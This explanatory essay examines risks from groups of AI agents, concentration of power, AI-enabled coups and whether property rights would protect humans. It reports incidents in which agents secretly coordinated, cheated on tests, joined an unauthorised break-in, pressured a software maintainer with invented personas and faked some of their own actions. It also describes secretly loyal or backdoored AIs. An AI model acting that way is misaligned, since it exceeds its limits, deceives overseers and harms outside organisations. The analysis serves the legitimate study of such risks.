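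A simple invented case shows how this could happen. Three agents each stop when told to, but each is also assigned to pick up work that another agent has dropped and to restart that agent after an hour. If an operator stops the first agent, the second takes over, and if the operator stops the second, the third takes over. By the time the operator gets to the third, the first is running again. The work never stops, even though every agent obeys every order. To stop it, the operator would have to know that there were three agents and reach them all at once.

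### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a very hard set of cybersecurity tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told the agents to communicate or to break in.

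The agents were trying to pass their tests, many of which were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon got the answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic grader would check how they had done it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. The break-in didn't help them, because OpenAI's grader didn't check how they had got their answers.

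The group developed something like management. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point done work that traced back to that agent. To help the rest, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tests, sometimes after others pressured them. But agents also ignored each other's requests and got in each other's way.

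Agents gave the group's instructions too much weight. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it recognised that attacking an outside company was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

Some agents refused to go along. A few left after noting that the activity was unethical, and others objected to particular tactics. Anderson wrote in late August that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group, but OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes some agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These agents could slow the others down, but they did not call in a human who could have ended the activity.

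The people in charge were slow to understand what was happening. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but those who handled a related outage in July didn't know what that meant. They rebuilt the affected system and unknowingly wiped the board, and agents had a new one running within days.

### Unauthorised actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

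In the most serious incident, one agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. The agents coordinated much more loosely than those at OpenAI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same test, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

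### What remains in dispute

Nobody seriously disputes that the agents communicated without permission, but people agree less about why. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents learned to work in teams. Anderson would find that less worrying than the alternative, that agents learned more generally that secret cooperation is useful. Since Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission, it would help to know whether their training was similar.

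It is also unclear how much the group changed its members. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the OpenAI message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were therefore not typical of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, most of which never found the board.

Anderson also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with a big goal needs more help. The OpenAI case only partly supports this. The agents gained access to several companies' systems, but they sought it for a very modest purpose and abandoned some of it when it didn't help with the test.

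Both organisations had switched off protections that ordinary users' models have. OpenAI later found that its models attacked computer systems less than a hundredth as often when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Similar behaviour is therefore less likely in everyday use, but companies also run powerful models internally, where the protections may be weaker.

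After the incidents, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. This counts against the possibility, raised by some commentators according to Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models. Outsiders also saw much of the evidence, and one of the independent investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

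The independent investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They state that they disclosed any important removals. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had faked some of their own actions in about 7% of the records, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

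### How far this evidence reaches

Most of these experiments were short. Huang's sellers had ten rounds and Anthropic's three programmers had four hours. Longer runs are expensive, since a single pass of Opus 5 teams through 74 of the scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' study already takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Short runs could exaggerate the problems, because agents have little time to build trust or a reputation. They could also miss problems that develop slowly, as a ten-week study of German petrol prices would have done.

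Most groups also consisted of copies of one model, usually one of Anthropic's. Even on OpenAI's message board, about 95% of the agents ran on a single internal model. Agents from several developers might be less likely to make the same mistake at once, but they might also find it harder to reach a truce.

Researchers chose the agents' goals, and in several experiments those goals could not all be met. But real owners may give agents conflicting goals by accident. Anthropic designed the experiment with three programming languages after seeing something similar among agents in actual use.

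Humans could still stop all of these groups, none of which owned its computers or could pay for new ones. AISI shut down all its runs within about an hour of the alarm. Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still in its systems, but most of the OpenAI agents were gone by then. A large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because a process outside the group had ended their runs.

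## Would power spread out or end up in few hands?

The companies and governments that owned the computers had the last word in these incidents. If AI agents came to do most of the world's work, much would depend on who was in that position. Even with millions of agents, power could become concentrated in three ways:

- A few people could own or command most of the AIs. A president with an army of obedient robots would be one example, and a family that owned half the world's data centres another.
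- A few models could run in most of the AIs. A million small firms might each have their own agents but depend on the same three developers.
- AIs as a class could hold what humans once held, such as property, public offices and the command of armies, even if no single AI had very much.

One of these outcomes can lead to another. If most agents run on one company's model, someone inside that company may find a way to command them all. If the model has goals its makers didn't intend, the AIs may end up in charge instead. Rich owners can also delegate so much to AIs that they keep legal title to their assets but no longer control them.

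### How an owner could fall behind

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Everything the company does would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace any harm to an owner. The owner would have real power at first, since she could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues think the owner of a successful company might prefer to let its AIs use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary.

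Suppose the company has assets of 100 and earns 10% a year. The owner gives the AIs a tenth of the profit and spends the rest. The AIs reinvest everything they get, also at 10%. In the first year the owner gets 9 and the AIs get 1, but after a little over 25 years the AIs' assets also reach 100 and keep growing. Nobody has cheated the owner, and she is as rich as ever, but the AIs caught up because they saved their income while she spent hers.

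Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax these companies and share out the money. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people's work, because AIs may have no use for leisure and so no reason to work less. Voters could also ban AIs from critical industries, let companies grow only if they had a good record, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models don't all end up with the same goals. This would all work if votes still counted, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

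### Why capital would matter more

There is a good argument that money will matter more once AI makes everything cheap, although some people expect it to matter less. Today it is hard to turn money into excellent work. A billionaire who wants a brilliant chip designer has to find her, recognise that she is brilliant and persuade her to leave a job she likes. If an AI were just as good, he could run as many copies as he had computers for.

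Income would then move from people who work to people who own capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 25% of all wages and owns 3% of the capital. If wages make up 60% of national income, this half gets 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 3%, or about 16%. If wages fall to 10% of national income, it gets about 5%. These people would still be better off in absolute terms if the economy had more than tripled in the meantime.

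In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel think the wealth gap would keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because its rate of return is higher than the economy's growth rate. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, extra machines needed workers to run them, so investment pushed wages up and returns down, but fully automated machines wouldn't need those workers.

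Trammell and Patel also point out that the best investments are increasingly private. Very rich investors can buy stakes in AI start-ups that ordinary pension savers can't. If private investments earned 12% a year and public ones 8%, a fortune invested privately would be 3 times as large as an initially equal one invested publicly after 30 years, and 38 times as large after a century. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

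They conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In the example of the two fortunes, an extra yearly tax of about 3.6% on the faster-growing one would keep the two equal. That rate is not outlandish, but the tax has to apply everywhere, or the owner will move the fortune somewhere untaxed.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, disputes this argument's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global capital tax could then help. The first claim does seem too strong as a forecast, since people may keep paying for human nurses, priests and footballers as long as they have money to spend. But a small labour share would have much the same effect as none, as the example of the poorer half shows.

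### Ways to share the wealth

A tax still leaves open what to do with the money. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital itself.

| Proposal | What people get | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Their votes for the government that pays it |
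| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The state's votes as a shareholder, indirectly |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them | Their own shareholder votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines or buildings | The power to direct, shut down or destroy them |

The case for going further down the table is that a basic income depends on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs its citizens' work. Shares pay dividends even if the company moves abroad. A kill switch would let people withhold their machines much as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish, and that badly designed ones on vital infrastructure would be immensely dangerous. They include kill switches mainly to show how far the idea of control could go.

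They also think the fear about basic income may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support pensioners and others whose work has little market value. If one rich person evades tax, the others' taxes in effect fund the courts that force him to pay, and each of the others pays partly because the rest would do the same to them. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but by the same reasoning so could one in which the rich all gave to charity because each expected the others to insist on it, and nobody proposes to rely on that.

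Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons not to just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, including those who wouldn't pay for it themselves, because a few owners would find it harder to dominate a society where many people have capital. And a large fund could make private investments that aren't open to small savers.

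A state fund that voted all its shares together might have more influence over companies than millions of citizen shareholders who never read the ballot. Whoever ran the state would hold that influence, so the fund could spread income widely while concentrating control. Universal basic capital avoids this as long as people don't sell their shares or hand their votes to the same few AI advisers. Both arrangements depend on whether anyone would still honour the ownership.

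### Is AI a natural monopoly?

How much wealth there is to share out, and who has it to begin with, depends partly on competition between AI companies. A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Control of AI could end up in few hands because a model is expensive to train and cheap to use. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly for this reason. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that one or a few firms already controlled parts of the supply chain. User data may also concentrate the market, because a popular model collects more data, which makes it better and so more popular.

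Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5, $5 billion to run ChatGPT for its users and $13 billion in yearly revenue. One firm serving this whole market would spend $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion between them because each would have to train a model. One firm is therefore cheaper, as the formula requires, but only by a seventh, and two firms could split the revenue and both make money. These figures leave out most of the cost of research. The leading companies were losing money overall, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. If a company must keep spending like that to compete, entering the market costs far more than $1 billion.

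People who expect power to spread out argue mainly that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million to match in two years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, compared with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and V3 was better.

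But catching up is this cheap only for developers who wait. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the $5 million doesn't include the research behind it. In December 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the leader by 93 days. Under the eight-month rule, a follower with that lag would still pay about 77% of the leader's cost. Any further saving has to come from something else, such as copying the leader's methods.

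But followers may not need to match the leader. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes 1,000 times as much, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets about 79% of the leader's performance, which is enough for most office work.

Some people think user data matters much less than it did. Models now improve largely by training on problems with checkable answers, and too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models started flattering users too much. Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input for o3 and later $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

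Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which AI companies compete strongly. The world economy is about six times its present size, and four AI companies have automated 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% as profit, so most of the gain goes to others. They concede that ordinary people may not receive it, since a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take it instead. They think the markets for advanced chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models.

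Even if everything goes well in this scenario, four companies' models do a large share of the world's work. Thin profit margins wouldn't prevent a flaw in one of those models from affecting a good part of the economy, or its maker from misusing the model.

### When AI does the research

Goldstein and Salib do not discuss AI that improves AI, which is the main reason to expect a small lead to become a large one. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe this expectation as central to what they call the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most of the research, the best AI makes the fastest progress, so the leader's advantage can only grow.

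The leader's advantage could grow even if followers stayed the same number of months behind. If AI's abilities, on some measure, double every year, a leader with a three-month head start is 19% more capable than its follower. If they double every month, it is eight times as capable. Customers might hardly notice, because they would still get a cheap copy of the leader's model three months later, but a defence ministry would care if its rival's hacking tools were eight times as good. AI companies can therefore compete fiercely on price while one of them has far more power than the others.

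This assumes that the follower can copy the leader. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, predicts that developers will hold back their most dangerous systems for safety reasons, and hold back others for longer than they do now. A leader could also use its advantage to buy up chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for rules that hurt them. But if chips rather than ideas limit the speed of research, a follower with more chips could overtake the leader. Leaks, staff moves and theft would also help followers.

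### Taking a country with very few people

Forethought's report examines how a small group, or one person, could use AI to seize a state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever attempts a coup won't need to persuade people who might refuse. The report describes three ways this could make a coup easier.

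Leaders could make AIs openly loyal to themselves. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do if an order was illegal. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so robots could carry out a coup even if they made up only part of the army.

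AIs could also have secret loyalties. In one of the report's scenarios, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal to him too. Eventually some of them design or run military systems, and no other human knows about their loyalty. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, although in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

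A few people could have sole access to the best AI systems. They might use these systems to hack an army's robots, design weapons in secret, or get excellent advice on constitutional loopholes. The systems could do this work without human staff, who might talk to a journalist.

All of this requires AI well beyond the systems of 2025, and some of these routes require armies to deploy it widely. The plotters would also need AIs that were actually loyal to them. Forethought notes that AIs which only pretended to be loyal might help with a coup and then take power themselves.

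### Making a coup harder

As a first safeguard, the report proposes rules requiring AIs to obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI systems, and not serve one party's interests when they work for the government. No single person should be able to command enough military AIs to stage a coup. Armies should buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should not all rely on the same developer's AI. Otherwise, rival robot makers could all deliver robots with the same secret loyalty.

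Developers would have to enforce these rules against their own bosses. Different teams could control different stages of training, several people could review every change to the code, and outside auditors could search the finished model for hidden aims. A digital fingerprint of the model, stored in several places, would show whether anyone had altered it later. Companies should also tell several independent bodies what their internal models can do.

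Sharing AI capabilities is also risky, because a tool that helps prevent a coup might help a terrorist. Forethought recommends making most capabilities public and giving the dangerous ones to a limited number of trusted groups, such as auditors, safety institutes and members of different branches of government. It particularly warns against letting just one group have the dangerous capabilities.

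A leader determined to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards. The authors accept this, but they think many leaders would try only if they had an easy opportunity. Some safeguards are also hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI supplier without the supplier's agreement.

Teaching military AIs to refuse illegal orders is hard because, in a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and the AIs would have to decide which to obey. Soldiers make that decision now. If AIs made it instead, a safeguard meant to stop one person from taking power would give the AIs more power.

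### One project or several?

Some people want the United States to combine its AI developers into a single national project, and a congressional commission has called for one modeled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters hope this would end the race between American companies, which gives each a reason to cut corners on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that a single project would probably reduce this racing, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could reduce some of it without a merger, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies check each other's systems and customers prefer products that work.

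If the United States pooled its computers, its lead over China in AI could grow or shrink. Suppose the United States is 24 months from a dangerous stage of AI and China is 30 months away. The United States could then pause for six months to work on safety without falling behind. If pooling saved it four months, it could pause for ten. But if China responded by pooling its own computers and saved five months, the American lead would shrink to five months. Pooling might also add bureaucracy, and a project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China might be hard to pause at all.

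Security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but it would be a much more attractive target. Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall, but tentatively opposes one because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened next for the whole world, and although it might give that power back, nobody could force it to.

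Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, argues more broadly for many centres of power in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. With a single centre, one accident, one successful attack or one deceptive AI could affect everything. A single centre could also lock in one group's values permanently, and it would attract ruthless people because whoever won the internal contest for control would win everything. Rivals with nuclear weapons might strike first if they thought another power was about to take over for good.

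That last danger could also come from a private company, because one about to pull far ahead of everyone else could frighten a rival government as much as an announced single project would. Having several developers helps only if they stay close enough together that none looks likely to win outright.

Duettmann concedes that with many centres of power, more people could get hold of AI that helps make biological weapons, someone might always be about to attempt a takeover, and competition could trap everyone in a result that nobody wants. She claims only that people have explored multipolar futures too little, not that such a future would definitely be safer.

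Much of the disagreement is about which disaster seems more likely. A single careless developer could cause some disasters. If each of ten projects had an independent 2% chance of leaking a tool for making a deadly virus, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%, compared with 2% for a single project that was equally careful. People who mainly fear engineered viruses therefore have reason to want fewer projects. But other centres of power can resist a dictatorship, which gives people who mainly fear a coup a reason to want more projects.

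Forethought has compared several arrangements in between. One is a coalition of countries that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. The report on coups suggests that if governments do create a single project, they should put it under several bodies, including legislators and courts, and let competing companies sell access to what it builds. Competition would keep prices down and get the technology to more people. But the companies would all be selling the same model, with the same flaws and any hidden loyalties it had.

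## Would property rights and trade protect humans?

Dividends, pensions and shares in AI companies help people only as long as nobody takes them away. There are three hopeful arguments that AIs strong enough to take whatever humans own would still leave it alone out of self-interest, even if they weren't kind.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think AIs would gain more from trading with people than from robbing them, if the law let AIs own property and make contracts. Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, thinks AIs would respect human property even if people had nothing left to sell, because each AI would fear being robbed next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares humans to pensioners, whom workers support through taxes because paying is easier than fighting the system or leaving it.

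### One fight or thousands of trades

An AI system today belongs to whoever made or bought it, and the owner may reprogram or delete it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this ownership becomes dangerous once an AI has goals its owner doesn't share, can plan ahead and has some chance of winning a conflict. The owner gains by replacing the AI, which is using expensive computers for goals the owner doesn't want. The AI can't reach its goals if it is deleted, so it gains by disempowering anyone who might delete it. Threats of punishment don't deter the AI, because it already expects to be deleted. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says that treating AIs as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

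Their game has the following payoffs, with the AIs' first. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Like the two brokers, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

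Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting AIs would be a fragile solution. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them but had to treat them somewhat better, in effect giving the AIs part of the humans' 5,000. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting. Humans would need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would then attack. A total of 5,000 can be divided to meet both conditions, but if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would meet both. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that cost them money every day.

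Contracts are easier to believe in because both sides gain from them. A contract not to fight would still be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein instead propose small, ordinary deals. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time to use as it liked, and either side could sue if the other cheated. AIs would also need the right to own what they earned and to sue people who damaged them, but probably not the right to vote.

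In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than even a fully successful attack would bring.

There is some evidence that trade discourages fighting between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

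### How patient the traders must be

In the model, a deal next century is worth as much as a deal today. If the two sides discount the future, adding more deals can make peace the better choice only if they are very patient, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally be enough. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trading will end for good. The expected value of trading for as long as possible is then 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000 however many deals the two sides plan. Peace has the higher expected value only if the chance is below 0.06%. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figure doesn't matter, but any payoffs would give a limit of this kind.

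Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by delivering goods. When peaceful trade is worth 5,001, each side does better by trading only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will trade too. When peaceful trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly describes the standoff between humans and an AI as having one peaceful outcome and one violent one. If the AI would get at least as much from confrontation as from peace, only the violent outcome remains. Property rights could help by making peace more valuable to the AI.

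Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might buy people's resources peacefully and then have no reason to keep the peace. In the long run, their proposal depends on AIs still wanting human labour.

### What humans could still sell

AIs might want human labour even if they were better than people at everything, because an AI that spends an hour on one job can't spend it on another. A worker has a *comparative advantage* in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would. In an invented example, an AI and a person can each make medicine or service computer racks.

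| | Doses made in an hour | Racks serviced in an hour | Doses given up per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 100 doses for every rack it services. Suppose it pays the person 20 doses for each rack they service instead. The person earns 40 doses in an hour, rather than the one they could have made alone. The AI pays those 40 doses but saves 12 minutes, enough time to make 200.

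This does not guarantee that the person can live on the wage. The AI will pay at most 100 doses a rack, or 1,600 for an eight-hour day. Suppose AIs could use the land and energy that support one person to make 1,000 doses a day. A worker earning 1,600 can outbid them and have some left over. Then suppose AIs become ten times as productive at both jobs. They still give up 100 doses per rack, so they will still pay at most 1,600 a day. But they could now make 10,000 doses with the same land and energy, so the worker can no longer afford the resources needed to stay alive.

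Something similar happened to working horses. They could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

Whether this would happen to people depends partly on what AIs run short of. If they were short of chips, a person whose work freed up computing time would be valuable, and feeding that person would take few of the AIs' resources. If they were short of land for solar panels, people would be occupying land the AIs could use. Firms could also build new AIs for any job that people still did, whereas countries can't manufacture replacements for their trading partners.

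A person who already owns enough land and energy to live on doesn't have to outbid anyone for them. But owning them protects that person only if AIs respect the property of people who do nothing useful.

### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that property rights and trade would protect humans. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would let AIs earn wages and own property once they had lasting goals of their own, which he thinks models like Claude Opus 4.5 lacked. People could no longer own AIs, but they could still own land, data centres and the companies that make AIs.

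Assadi's main example is Alaska. Excluding federal property, the state has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would win a war against Alaska. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop investing.

He also points to "war communism" in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks seized factories without compensation, took grain from peasants and tried to end private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%.

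Assadi imagines three kinds of AI: A is the weakest, B is better and C is the best. If B and C robbed idle humans, A would fear losing its own savings when it becomes obsolete. Even if C had nothing to fear for itself, it might leave humans alone because frightened workers could strike or demand higher pay.

The Russian example is weaker evidence than it looks. Russia was fighting a civil war straight after a world war, so the seizures explain only part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also took grain from the people who grew it, who then had less reason to grow more. Taking property from people who don't work doesn't reduce production in this way.

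Japan after the Second World War is a closer comparison. The government forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and resold it to the tenants. From the mid-1950s to the early 1970s the economy grew by about 9% a year, so other owners evidently didn't stop investing for fear of being next. The landlords kept their votes and much of their other property, which makes this a mild case. But a society can apparently take a great deal from one group without frightening others if it is clear who belongs to that group.

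### Where AIs might draw the line

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that AIs could take property only from those who contribute nothing. Assadi replied that this would still frighten every AI that expects to become obsolete. His reply assumes that AI keeps improving and that old AIs can't simply upgrade themselves. He said that if they could, perhaps people could too. Filan thought it would be much harder to upgrade a human brain than a mind designed for upgrades.

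Filan also imagined AIs that would never become obsolete and did 60% of all work, while weaker AIs did the rest. The stronger AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck their own data centres first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. They agreed that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to defend the computers.

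Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to treat human property differently from each other's. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn, which you wouldn't call theft. AIs could take human property and still respect each other's, especially if they could check each other's honesty directly.

They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the humans must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though they don't claim to know when or how the arrangement would end.

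Assadi thinks we don't trade with animals because they can't understand an offer, and that people who compare humans to animals overlook this. If ants could understand one, we might pay them to clean pipes. He prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. However, the police would also help the man, he can vote, and Amazon's managers and customers don't want to live in a country where companies rob people. If AIs ran the police and did all the buying, the man would have to rely on Amazon's fear of setting a precedent.

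Filan objected that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might one day treat them. AIs, by contrast, will know that stronger AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about this a lot, and Filan's impression is that most of them aren't vegetarian.

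Fear of precedent also would not restrain a single AI that dominates all the others. Assadi thinks a rapid takeover by one AI is unlikely, because AIs are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so they will depend on human institutions for a long time. In January 2026, before METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress, he put the chance that AI would improve its own software explosively at 5–10%.

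### What conquerors took

Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything, even when they were much more powerful than the people they conquered. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948. In one story, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

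These examples support Salib and Goldstein better than they support Assadi. The Spanish and British needed local rulers to help them govern, and the Mongols could tax farmers only if the farmers were alive, but AIs might not need human rulers or farmers.

Both proposals are harder to reconcile with what happened to the Cherokee. President Thomas Jefferson wanted them to replace hunting with modern farming, so that they would need less land and could be pressured into selling the rest. They took up farming and created a government similar to that of the United States. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The United States removed most of them from it anyway, under President Andrew Jackson and his successor.

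Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other Native nations learned not to trust American promises, and the wars that followed were expensive. But the Cherokee had done much of what he wants humans and AIs to do. They had joined the same property system, signed treaties and won in court. White Americans kept investing in their own farms because they knew their land wouldn't be taken.

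Filan worries that one theft could lead to more, since breaking the rules once gives everyone less reason to keep them. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking human property. If there were 200 AIs and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would steal would be about 63%. Assadi hopes other AIs would stop the thief to protect the system, as the American government should have stopped the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

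Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. When the British arrived around 1800, rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years, and their technology was far simpler than that of the British. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in a war during the 1820s and early 1830s, and the colony sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi expects humans to be safer because the gap between them and AIs will start small and both will share one property system from the beginning.

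He also says, wrongly, that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In the early 1830s, the colonial government's agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with Aboriginal leaders, and the colony broke promises he made to persuade them to leave. (Their descendants still live in Tasmania today.) The two sides could talk, but the settlers wanted the grassland for sheep, and the Tasmanians had nothing to offer that the settlers wanted as much.

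### Pensioners and lawful theft

A well-paid American worker gives up roughly a fifth of their income to support old people, most of them strangers. Patel argues that the worker doesn't have to love pensioners to pay, because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, although this might change if the tax rate were 99%. He thinks AIs could accept a similar arrangement if the rules weren't too harsh, and that humans start from a strong position because they own the computers, the factories and nearly everything else.

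Supporting humans could be very cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. The low cost would make humans easier to tolerate, but it would not give AIs a reason to support them. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have parents, expect to grow old and live in countries where pensioners vote. AIs may have no such reasons, in which case only the difficulty of organising a change would protect people.

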